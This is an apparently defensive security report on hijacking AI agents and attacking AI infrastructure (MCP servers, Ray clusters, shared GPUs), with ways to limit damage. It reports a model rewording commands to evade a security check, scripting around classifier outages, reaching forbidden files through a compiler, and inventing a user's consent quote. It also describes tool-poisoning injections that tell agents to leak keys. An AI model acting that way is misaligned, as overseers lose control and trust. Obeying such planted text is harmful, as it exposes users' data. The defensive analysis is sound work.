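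Attackers who can connect to an agent's tools can use them without having to trick the model. When a client connects, an MCP server gives it a list of the server's tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The client can then ask the server to run one. If the server doesn't require a login, an attacker can run the same tools as the company's agent, with whatever credentials the server has.

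SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on exposed MCP servers that let callers manage computing clusters, open customer records and send bulk WhatsApp messages. Some had a tool that could run any system command. A tool that only reads files can be nearly as dangerous, because many servers keep their keys in unencrypted files. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, found that around 48% of the MCP servers they reviewed recommended insecure ways of storing secrets.

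Attackers took some time to exploit this. In 2025 GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, ran three kinds of decoy MCP server: one with no login, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's server with a key left in view. According to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), none recorded an attack written specifically for MCP, and GreyNoise concluded that attackers were not yet targeting these servers as a class.

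By the summer of 2026, attackers were exploiting open tool servers. A decoy server without a login that ran from May to July received visits from about 1,000 sources, according to OffSeq, which carries the findings from the threat-data exchange AlienVault OTX. Of these, 596 used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and 24 exploited the server. The 24 ran 628 system commands, read 255 files and made 248 queries to a store of secrets. Nineteen were looking for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container.

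Somebody later used three of the stolen credentials against a live Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. In two cases they ran models through Bedrock, Amazon's model service, a form of abuse called LLMjacking. Zeltser, who has published a design for a decoy MCP server, explains that researchers can detect this kind of use by stocking the decoy with fake cloud credentials that send an alert when anyone tries them.

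Tool calls on the decoy rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. A few busy attackers could account for much of this increase, since only 24 sources exploited the server. But Amazon's much larger network of decoys shows a similar trend. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* that attempts to exploit flaws in AI software increased from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time before such an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

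The attacker can be an agent too. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that connected to an Amazon decoy posing as an MCP server. It read the tool descriptions and within 348 milliseconds picked out the tool that returned cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection. It then tried to create lasting access and list the contents of the cloud account. Developers write tool descriptions to help models choose the right tool quickly, which also helps an attacker's model.

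A login doesn't make an MCP server safe if the server itself has a flaw. The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. An attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, notes that Mittwald suspects the attacker used AI tools but has offered only the timing of log entries as evidence.

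### Malicious and altered tool descriptions

An MCP server can also attack the agent that connects to it. The host application puts the server's tool descriptions into the prompt so that the model knows which tools are available. The maker of a malicious server can therefore write instructions into a description, and the model may follow them even if it never calls that tool.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs publicized an attack called tool poisoning, which places instructions to the model in a tool's description. For example, an employee might connect a coding agent to a free weather service whose description says that, for accurate results, the model must first read a certain settings file and include the contents in its request. If that file contains cloud keys, an agent that follows the instructions sends them to the service. The employee sees a tool called "weather"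 and may never read the full description.

MCP's separation between servers helps little here. A weather server can't read what the agent sends to the company's email server, but the tool descriptions from both servers end up in the same prompt. The weather tool's description could include an instruction to copy every outgoing email to an extra address, and the model would use the legitimate email tool to do it.

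A server can also change its tool descriptions after a user has approved it. Researchers demonstrated this in April 2025 in an attack involving WhatsApp. The owner of a remote server can make the change without anyone at the company installing an update. If the approval covers only the tool's name, it still applies after the tool starts doing something else.

### Borrowed authority

In all of these attacks, someone with few rights gets a more privileged agent to act for them. Ravia compares EchoLeak to a long-standing problem on Unix systems, where certain programs run with high privileges no matter who starts them. A user who can manipulate such a program can reach files they couldn't open themselves. Security researchers call a program misused this way a confused deputy.

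Employees can use an agent to get data they aren't allowed to see, without hiding instructions in anything it reads. Suppose a company lets all staff question a reporting agent whose service account can read the entire personnel database. An intern asks it for a manager's salary. The database checks the agent's rights, returns the salary, and records only the agent's name in its log. Unless another part of the system checks the intern's own rights, the intern can read whatever the agent can.

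If the agent ran with the asker's permissions, the intern would get nothing. This restriction would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot already read only what its user could read, and the attacker wanted that user's data.

### A rule for ranking agents

The programmer Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta", in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, for three properties that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Checking for these properties is a good test for leaks, but Cline's agent did damage without access to private documents. A ranking should therefore also cover which actions an agent can take.

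One simple rule is to score each agent from 1 to 3 on three questions and multiply the scores.

| Score | Whose text does it read? | What can it do without approval? | Which credentials can it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few named colleagues | Show text to its user | None, or only for public or test data |
| 2 | All staff, or known customers and suppliers | Send data out or change records | One person's mail and files |
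| 3 | Anyone | Run programs or install software | Production, payment or publishing systems, or many people's data |

The text score stands in for the chance of compromise in the earlier risk formula, and the other two scores stand in for the damage that could follow. Three invented agents show how the rule works.

| Agent | Text | Actions | Credentials | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant that replies to customers by itself | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
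| Issue agent on a public code project, which runs tests | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Finance agent that prepares payments for six accountants to approve | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The finance agent has the most valuable credentials but ranks last, because outsiders can't easily get text to it and a person approves each payment. The other two agents score 12 and 9, a gap too small to mean much, so the company should look at both first.

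The issue agent's rank depends on what counts as "reach". If the agent shares a cache with the job that publishes releases, as Cline's agent did, its credentials score is 3 and its product is 27. A team that scores only the keys stored next to the agent would miss this.

The actions score is similarly easy to get wrong. Before the fix, Copilot's correct score was 2, because its answers could make the browser load images, which was a way to send data out. It would have scored 1 if it could only show text to its user, as it appeared to. Multiplying the 2 by its scores for taking in text from anyone and having access to one person's files gives 12.

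If an MCP server accepts connections from the internet without a login, anyone can use its tools without having to fool a model. The company should take that server offline before working through the list of agents.

Small changes can also reorder the list. If the accountants let the finance agent read suppliers' invoices that arrive at a public email address, the agent's text score rises to 3 and its product to 9. If they also let it pay small invoices without approval, the product rises to 18 and the finance agent moves ahead of the mail assistant.

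## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A company should assume that an attacker will sometimes control what an agent's model writes, and should limit what that output can do. Removing malicious instructions before the model reads them and training the model to ignore them both help, but neither is reliable enough for an agent with access to valuable data.

### How filters perform against determined attackers

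Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most had stopped nearly all attacks in their designers' own tests, but designers commonly test with a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

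In one method, a language model repeatedly rewrote an attack, keeping the versions that worked best. The table shows how well this method worked against prompt injection defences. The tests differed, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The program repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
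| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | The program runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Against a fixed set of attacks, the first two defences had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

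The method received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that a stranger sending emails would lack. But the researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario despite limited feedback. One attack that got past a detector merely described an invented company policy requiring an extra step. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block real company policies. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

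### Failure rates of recent models

Models have become much harder to hijack. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report its developer published with the model. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single hijacking attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan.

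In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a test with 110 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0264)^10 ≈ 0.235, or 23.5%.

In ten attempts per scenario, the attackers succeeded at least once in 10 of the 110 scenarios, or 9.1%. Repetition helped less than the formula predicts because the successes were concentrated in those few scenarios, but it still more than tripled the attacker's chance of success.

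An attacker with many targets doesn't need to attack any of them repeatedly. By sending one email to each of 1,000 assistants that fail 2.64% of the time, the attacker would hijack about 26 of them on average, whether or not the failures are independent.

No attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios tested against Fable 5.1 in auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. This is a large improvement, but 110 scenarios are too few to show that the attack success rate is zero. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. Anthropic's testers also developed the attacks against an older model, so they were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

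Results also depend heavily on the test. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but in the September test, with safeguards off, attacks on the same model succeeded in 7 of 110. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came in attempts where the product had switched to an older model, as it does for some cybersecurity and biology content. A company should therefore test every model its agent may run on.

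### Removing one of three properties

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists three properties of an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't complete a data theft, even if an attacker controls the model.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

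- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changing records, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

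Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant either reads mail only from trusted senders, works without real private data, or sends messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. For a retailer's support desk, the first version excludes most customers and the second can't look up their orders. Only the third is useful, and a person has to check its replies to new customers.

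Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't yet appreciate how much these conditions restrict the use of agents. Much office work combines private data, such as customer records, invoices and source code, with untrusted text, such as customers' emails and suppliers' documents. This work usually also requires sending the result to someone.

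An agent can sometimes partly avoid this drawback by changing its properties during a session. In Meta's example, it first searches the internet without access to internal systems, then gets that access after permanently losing the ability to communicate. It should lose the ability to change records at the same time, because any malicious instruction from a web page is still in the prompt.

The rule doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as false statements in the agent's answers. It also depends on classifying the agent correctly. Cline's issue agent, for example, had property B only through the cache it shared with the publishing job. Similarly, a trusted sender becomes untrusted when an attacker takes over their mailbox.

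### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets an agent handle private data and untrusted text together by keeping the text away from the model that decides what to do. If a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, that model plans the steps without reading the notes.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
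2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes where the planning model can't see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the company's policy allows this use of it.

If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the second model may write something odd in the summary. But the program has no step that emails a stranger, and the second model can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

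An attacker can still put false statements in the summary or influence a choice already written into the program. For example, if the program pays invoices marked "urgent" on the same day, a fraudulent supplier can write "urgent" on an invoice to get paid sooner.

CaMeL makes agents considerably less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, with and without CaMeL. With it, the models completed about 22 fewer tasks per hundred on average, and the two strongest about 13 fewer. One difficulty is that the planning model writes its program before seeing any data, so the researchers had to add each tool's output format to its description. The agent also can't change its plan after reading something unexpected. CaMeL therefore suits requests whose steps are known in advance much better than an instruction such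 as "deal with whatever this customer asks".

CaMeL reduced the average success rate of planted injections from 12.9% to 0.2% in tests on systems where one agent passes work to others. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent passed outside text to another.

In a separate demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send Julie a summary. A malicious instruction in the database ended up in the coordinating agent's message. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The system was insecure even though each agent in it was using CaMeL correctly.

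The researchers solve this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, with the interpreter enforcing the division. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed about three fewer tasks per hundred than with ordinary CaMeL. The attack result is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-5.5 resisted all the same attacks without CaMeL. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the planning models never receive the attacker's text.

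### Access controls outside the model

A company can also limit a hijacked agent with access controls that work for any software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys. As with separate keys for users, this lets the company trace an agent's actions and block that agent without blocking the others.

The agencies also advise replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete and cover only what the job requires. An attacker who steals a ten-minute credential for one customer's order can do very little with it. A hijacked agent can still misuse a credential while it is valid, so limiting the credential's scope matters as much as limiting its lifetime.

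The system that holds the data should check permissions at every request. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using rights that the company has since withdrawn. The system should also check the rights of the person the agent is working for.

These checks need to be outside the model and independent of how it words a command. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 found that, in less than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around restrictions to finish a task, with no attacker involved. In one case, a faulty security check was blocking the model's commands, so it rewrote a command to keep the check from recognising it. Anthropic's auto mode blocked the attempt. Rewording a command doesn't get past a database that refuses the request because the credential lacks the necessary rights.

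During an outage of auto mode's classifier, a near-final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages. An agent should therefore be unable to act while a required check is unavailable. The agencies similarly advise that when a case is uncertain, agents stop by default and refer it to a person.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and connections an agent can use. Sophos describes two approaches. OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, but users have to switch this on, and its documentation says the boundary isn't perfect. A program called nono uses the operating system's kernel to block an agent's access to sensitive files, and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory.

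An agent can get around a sandbox by misusing the services the sandbox connects to. One of Anthropic's partners ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to access.

A list of allowed destinations limits where stolen data can go. The list should exclude any service that forwards requests, since EchoLeak used one to get past Microsoft's list. As a further restriction, Meta suggests letting a travel assistant visit only web addresses that came from a trusted source. An address the model composes itself could contain the user's private data.

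Logs should show which agent acted, whose request it was working on, what tool it used and what information it had retrieved. With that record, investigators can trace a suspicious payment back to the email that caused it. The agencies advise denying agents write access to the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### Human approval and fatigue

The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, resetting a system or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could otherwise classify its own actions as harmless.

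Approval protects the company only if people read what they approve. Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. Neither Meta nor the agencies give a figure for how often people approve harmful requests, so the evidence for approval fatigue here is mostly reasoning about workload, though that reasoning is fairly persuasive. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, an agent that asks for approval 200 times a day requires 100 minutes of checking, nearly all of it on harmless actions, while an agent that asks ten times a day requires five minutes.

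Some developers are replacing routine approvals with software. Willison reports that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode looks for prompt injections and uses a classifier to decide whether to allow an action. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it is a model too, and attackers can adapt to it. In Anthropic's browser test, one attack succeeded against the older Fable 5 even with auto mode on. A classifier is probably better than a person who approves everything without reading, but a company should still have a person check large payments and other actions it can't undo.

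The agent must not be able to supply the approval. In one case Anthropic found, a deletion required the user's explicit consent, and Fable 5.1 provided a quotation the user had never written. Approval should go directly from the person to the software that enforces it. The approval screen should take the recipient, amount and attachments from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly.

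### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The six agencies come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They released their guidance on 1 May, as CISA (2026) announced. It covers more than hijacking and divides the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more rights than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and can then change contracts and approve payments.
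- Design and configuration risks include outside components with too many rights and poor separation between agents.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in an unwanted way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which can spread one agent's error or malicious instruction to others.
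- Accountability risks arise when a decision passes through several agents and nobody can establish which one caused a mistake.

The agencies mainly advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

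Taken literally, this restriction would rule out much of what companies want agents for. A support agent that reads customers' orders handles personal data, and a coding agent handles source code. But the guidance isn't entirely consistent. It recommends temporary credentials for privileged actions and human approval for high-impact ones, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. It also advises companies to increase an agent's access in stages as they gain experience. The restriction makes most sense as a starting point, which a company can relax for a particular task once it has limited the damage a hijacked agent could do there.

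### An email assistant before and after

The retailer's support agent shows the benefits and drawbacks of these limits. In the original version, one model reads each customer's email and can look up any order, issue refunds and send email to any address, using a permanent key.

In the new version, a model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and one of five types of request. Ordinary software checks that the sender's address matches the order and gets a five-minute credential that works only for that order. A second model, which never sees the email, writes a reply from the form and the order record. The software removes any links and images and sends the reply only to the address on the order. A member of staff must approve any refund, which can go only to the original payment method.

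| What a malicious email tries to do | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Get recent orders sent to a stranger | The agent can look them up and send them | The credential covers one order, and the reply goes to its customer |
| Get a refund on someone else's order | The agent can issue it | Staff see the request, and the money can go only to the original payer |
| Make the agent send customers a fraudulent link | The agent can write to any address | The second model never reads the email, and the software removes links |

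In Meta's terms, the first model has only property A, and the second has B and C. This division fails if the order record contains text that a customer typed, such as a delivery note, so the software has to leave those fields out. An attacker who forges a customer's address can still trigger an unexpected message to that customer, and staff can still approve a refund they should have refused.

Under the scoring rule for agents, the original version scores 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. The new version scores 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, if a reply that can go only to the order's customer counts as showing text to a user.

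The extra work for staff depends on how many emails fit the form. Suppose, as an invented example, that the retailer receives 200 emails a day and the original agent handled all of them. In the new version, 120 questions about orders still get automatic replies. Staff approve 20 refunds at 30 seconds each and answer the other 60 emails themselves at four minutes each. That adds 250 minutes of work a day, 240 of them for emails that don't fit the form. If 20 of those emails ask to change a delivery date, adding that request to the form would save up to 80 minutes, but it would also let the agent change records, so the retailer would have to decide which changes need approval.

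## Internal compute: clusters, schedulers and shared GPUs

Unlike an agent whose credential covers a single order, which can reach almost nothing else, a job on a GPU cluster can usually reach many other systems, because most cluster software trusts anything already on the internal network.

### How a cluster is built

Training a large model takes far more GPUs than fit in one machine, so companies connect many machines into a cluster. An engineer sends a job, meaning a program and its settings, to the head node, the machine that coordinates the others. The scheduler on the head node finds machines with free GPUs, called workers, and starts the program on them. The workers read training data from shared storage, exchange results over a fast network after each training step, and regularly save checkpoints of the model to the shared storage. Inference clusters, which answer requests with a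 trained model, have much the same parts, but their workers keep a model loaded and wait for requests.

Few of these connections require a login. PyTorch's developers warn that, for speed, the widely used training framework's features for training across several machines have no authorisation and send messages unencrypted. Network file shares often accept whatever user identity the connecting machine reports, so an attacker with administrator rights on one worker may be able to read every user's files.

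Ray's workers also exchange data in a Python format that can run code when the receiving worker loads it. Ray doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from one another or control what each developer may do there. Its maintainers advise users who need such isolation to run separate clusters.

These choices suit a small research group whose members trust each other. They are much riskier when hundreds of employees, several agents and an automated build system can all submit jobs.

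### Why Ray had no login

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company does not consider Ray's missing login, CVE-2023-48022, a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale draws the security boundary around the whole cluster. It treats anyone who can send a request to the dashboard as already inside that boundary and allowed to run code, so in its view the missing login gives them no new power. Anyscale also feared that users would rely on a built-in login and neglect to secure the network.

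The argument is right about how Ray works, and a login wouldn't have separated one job from another. Its weakness is the assumption that owners would build the boundary themselves. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the first known attacks on open clusters to September 2023, two months before the CVE was published, and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, most static scanning tools didn't report the flaw because its status was disputed.

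In 2023, Anyscale promised to add a login to Ray as an extra layer of defence. It arrived two years later in version 2.52.0, but was off by default. VulnCheck lists that default as a separate flaw, CVE-2025-34351, with a severity of 9.3. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for clusters that a script starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. A head node that someone starts by hand without a token still runs unprotected in 2.59 and only logs a warning. In 2.61, it won't start unless the owner has explicitly turned the login off.

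The login is a secret token that every user and machine in the cluster shares. It never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted in a file, so a thief who copies it from a laptop can use it until someone replaces it. The token keeps out strangers, but Ray can't use it to tell one engineer from another. Ray can instead use the permissions of Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines, to give each user separate access.

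### The ShadowRay 2.0 campaign

In November 2025, researchers at Oligo Security found attackers taking over Ray clusters exposed to the internet and using them to find more. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the attackers first looked for servers that would run their commands by sending many addresses a harmless job that made the server contact a domain they controlled. They then submitted real jobs and, when one failed, used the error messages in Ray's job log to correct their code.

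To spread within a cluster, they got a list of its working machines from Ray and scheduled a copy of their program on each one. This lateral movement required no stolen password or second flaw. A firewall between the cluster and the internet would have blocked the first job, but once that job was running, nothing in Ray limited it to one machine.

The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency. Their program took about 60% of a cluster's processors, which left the owner's jobs running and probably delayed discovery. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Infected machines fetched new instructions from a GitLab page every 15 minutes. After GitLab removed the page on 5 November, the attackers moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they were back within two hours.

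One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. At that price, attackers who used 60% of its capacity for mining would deprive the owner of about $150,000 worth of computing a month, even if they earned much less from it.

The attackers also took database credentials from the settings of running jobs, and these gave full control of a database behind a live application. On another server the researchers found a network drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers could have stolen such models, but they don't report that anyone did. (They also say the archive would unpack to petabytes, which would require compression of more than 4,000 to one and is hard to believe for model weights.)

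Other criminals soon adopted the method. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) counted 803 attempts to exploit the missing login in the last quarter of 2025: 45 in October, 386 in November and 372 in December. Some came from three established botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one operator's control.

### Counting exposed Ray servers

Reports of the campaign differ widely on the number of exposed Ray servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz put it above 230,000, while Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* puts it at just over 5,000.

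The larger figure comes from a Shodan search and counts everything that looked like Ray, including some honeypots. Oligo confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and did not say how many. The smaller figure comes from unnamed "security scans", with no date or method, so it can't be used to correct the larger one.

Earlier counts disagreed too. In March 2024, Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, while Censys's *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) gave 315 affected hosts. In July 2026, Censys's count for all 44 AI products was about 268,000, over 40% of it n8n. Unless Censys left Ray out of that count, most of Shodan's 230,000 matches either disappeared within eight months or were never working Ray servers.

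The 230,000 figure is best treated as an upper limit on the number of systems that look like Ray from outside. The number of clusters that would accept a job from a stranger is unknown, but thousands seems more plausible than hundreds of thousands. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* gives 230,000 as the number of servers the attackers scanned, which Oligo did not measure.

A company can check its own Ray clusters with a tool from Anyscale that lists the ports Ray uses on a machine and tests whether an outside server can reach them.

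### How a web page can reach an internal cluster

Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. Those programs include the browser, which runs code from every site the developer visits. CVE-2025-62593 let those sites send jobs to Ray through the browser.

Browsers normally stop a page from one site from communicating freely with another, but they identify a site by its name, and the name's owner decides which address it points to. In a DNS rebinding attack, the name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers a page containing a script. The attacker then points the name to the laptop itself or to a machine on the office network. The browser still treats it as the same site and lets the script send requests there.

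Ray's developers tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any whose User-Agent header contained "Mozilla", as those of all common browsers do. But OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) explains that Firefox and Safari let a script change this header. A bug in Chrome prevents the change, so Chrome was not vulnerable. For the attack to work, a developer only had to open a malicious page or a page showing a malicious advertisement. The script could also use the browser as a confused deputy to reach Ray clusters elsewhere on the company's private network.

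Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. Three months later, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) recorded a related one, CVE-2026-27482. Ray blocked browser requests that create or change something but not those that delete it, so a web page could delete jobs or shut down a model service. Both flaws arose because Ray relied on recognising browsers instead of requiring a login.

Organisations disagreed about the severity of the first flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) rates it 9.6 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* lowers the rating from critical to important, because the victim must visit a page and the rebinding must succeed. That reasoning fits an attack on one chosen developer, but an attacker who buys advertisements needs only some of the viewers to be running Ray.

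CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it. In November 2025, CISA had rated the flaw as not automatable and as giving an attacker total control, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*. For those ratings, the directive's table sets a deadline of three days for a publicly exposed machine and 14 for any other. An agency would probably tag a developer's laptop as unexposed and give it the longer deadline, although the attack was designed for such machines.

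CISA published no details of the attacks, so it isn't clear whether anyone used the browser route. The one well-documented case didn't use it. In *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho reports that the RondoDox botnet sent an exploit to decoy servers on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE was published, when a demonstration was already available. The requests came directly over the internet, with "Mozilla" and an email address in the User-Agent header. Ray's filter would have rejected them because of the word "Mozilla". Toyama found requests with the same email address in that header and counted them under the older flaw. The two researchers probably saw the same attacks, so statistics for the two CVEs may overlap.

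A claim that a cluster is internal therefore needs testing from at least three positions. A test from the internet finds accidental public addresses. A test from an ordinary employee's laptop shows what an attacker could reach through a hijacked laptop or browser, and a test from inside a job shows what an attacker could reach after taking over a worker. Old copies of Ray also turn up outside clusters, and Anyscale tells users to check pinned versions in code projects, the images build machines start from, and long-running notebooks.

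### Container escape on shared GPU machines

Companies often divide a large GPU machine among several teams or customers, called tenants, by giving each a container. Because containers share the host machine's kernel, an attacker who breaks out of one can often control the host and every other container on it.

GPUs weaken the separation between a container and its host. A container needs driver files and device access from the host before it can use a GPU, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides them as the container starts. Part of the toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed that this part accepted environment variables from the container's image, the packaged file it starts from. One of these variables tells Linux programs to load an extra library before any others, so whoever built the image could make the toolkit load their code with administrator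 rights on the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in toolkit version 1.17.8.

It was the third serious escape flaw in the toolkit in less than a year. NVIDIA's September 2024 fix for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete, which led to a second CVE in February 2025. Attackers can also escape a container through a careless setting, as the Kestra intruder did in 2026 by using the container software's control socket.

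The damage from an escape depends on who shares the host. If one team uses the whole machine for its own images, an attacker who escapes gains the host's credentials but little else that the team's job couldn't already reach. If several departments share it, someone in marketing who runs a downloaded image could expose the research department's models. On a rented machine with several customers, any customer who can supply an image could read or alter the others' data and weights, and the victims could not patch the host themselves.

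Giving each tenant a virtual machine is a stronger barrier than containers alone, because each tenant has a separate kernel and an escape from a container leads only to that tenant's own virtual machine. Dividing a GPU in hardware separates the tenants' GPU memory, but it does not replace virtual machines, because tenants in ordinary containers still share the host kernel. A company can reserve whole machines for its most valuable models, though this leaves some GPUs idle.

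A company that rents shared GPUs should ask the provider which of these barriers it uses and how fast it updates the toolkit.

### Controls inside the network

The first step is to require a login between internal services, including those that only other machines use. With mutual TLS, both sides of a connection prove their identity and encrypt the traffic, so someone on the network can't read Ray's token. Setting this up by hand for every cluster is tedious, so platforms have begun to automate it. Anyscale announced automatic certificate management for Ray on Kubernetes, and Red Hat applies network isolation and mutual TLS to each Ray cluster users create on its AI platform. Automatic settings are better than a written policy because many people start clusters for a few days and never read the policy.

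Separate networks limit what a hijacked job can reach. The management network carries the scheduler's controls and the tools that restart or reinstall machines, and jobs have no reason to connect to it. The storage network should limit each job to reading its own data and writing its own results. On the job network, workers need to communicate with others on the same job but seldom with another team's workers. The owner of the 240-gigabyte archive could have limited the damage this way, because an attacker on one worker would have found only the files the current job needed.

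Jobs from less trusted sources, such as outside partners, agents or automated tests of strangers' code, should run on a separate cluster. A different queue on the same Ray cluster doesn't help, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs from one another.

Workers should also be unable to query the cloud metadata service. Kubernetes poses a similar risk because it can place an access token for itself in every container. Google Cloud advises turning this off for Ray, since Ray jobs aren't expected to call Kubernetes. It also recommends limiting the processors and memory each cluster may use, which would cap the cost of a hijacked cluster that can add machines automatically.

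Toyama recommends blocking unauthorised outgoing web traffic, but a list of approved sites may not stop an attack. The ShadowRay attackers downloaded their tools from GitLab and GitHub, which many companies would have approved. Their mining traffic was encrypted and used the same port as ordinary secure websites, so a rule based on ports would have let it through. A company can avoid both problems by copying the packages its jobs need to an internal server and allowing workers to connect only to that server.

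Operators should monitor GPU use at the hardware level. Ray's dashboard would have shown nothing unusual on the cluster with hidden mining, but NVIDIA's own tools or the electricity consumption would probably have shown the load.

### How long it takes to copy model weights

A company can't take back stolen weights, whereas it can replace stolen keys and end the cost of stolen compute by removing the attacker. Whoever has the weights can run the model without paying, remove its safety training and study it for weaknesses. But the weights of large models are big files, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with passwords.

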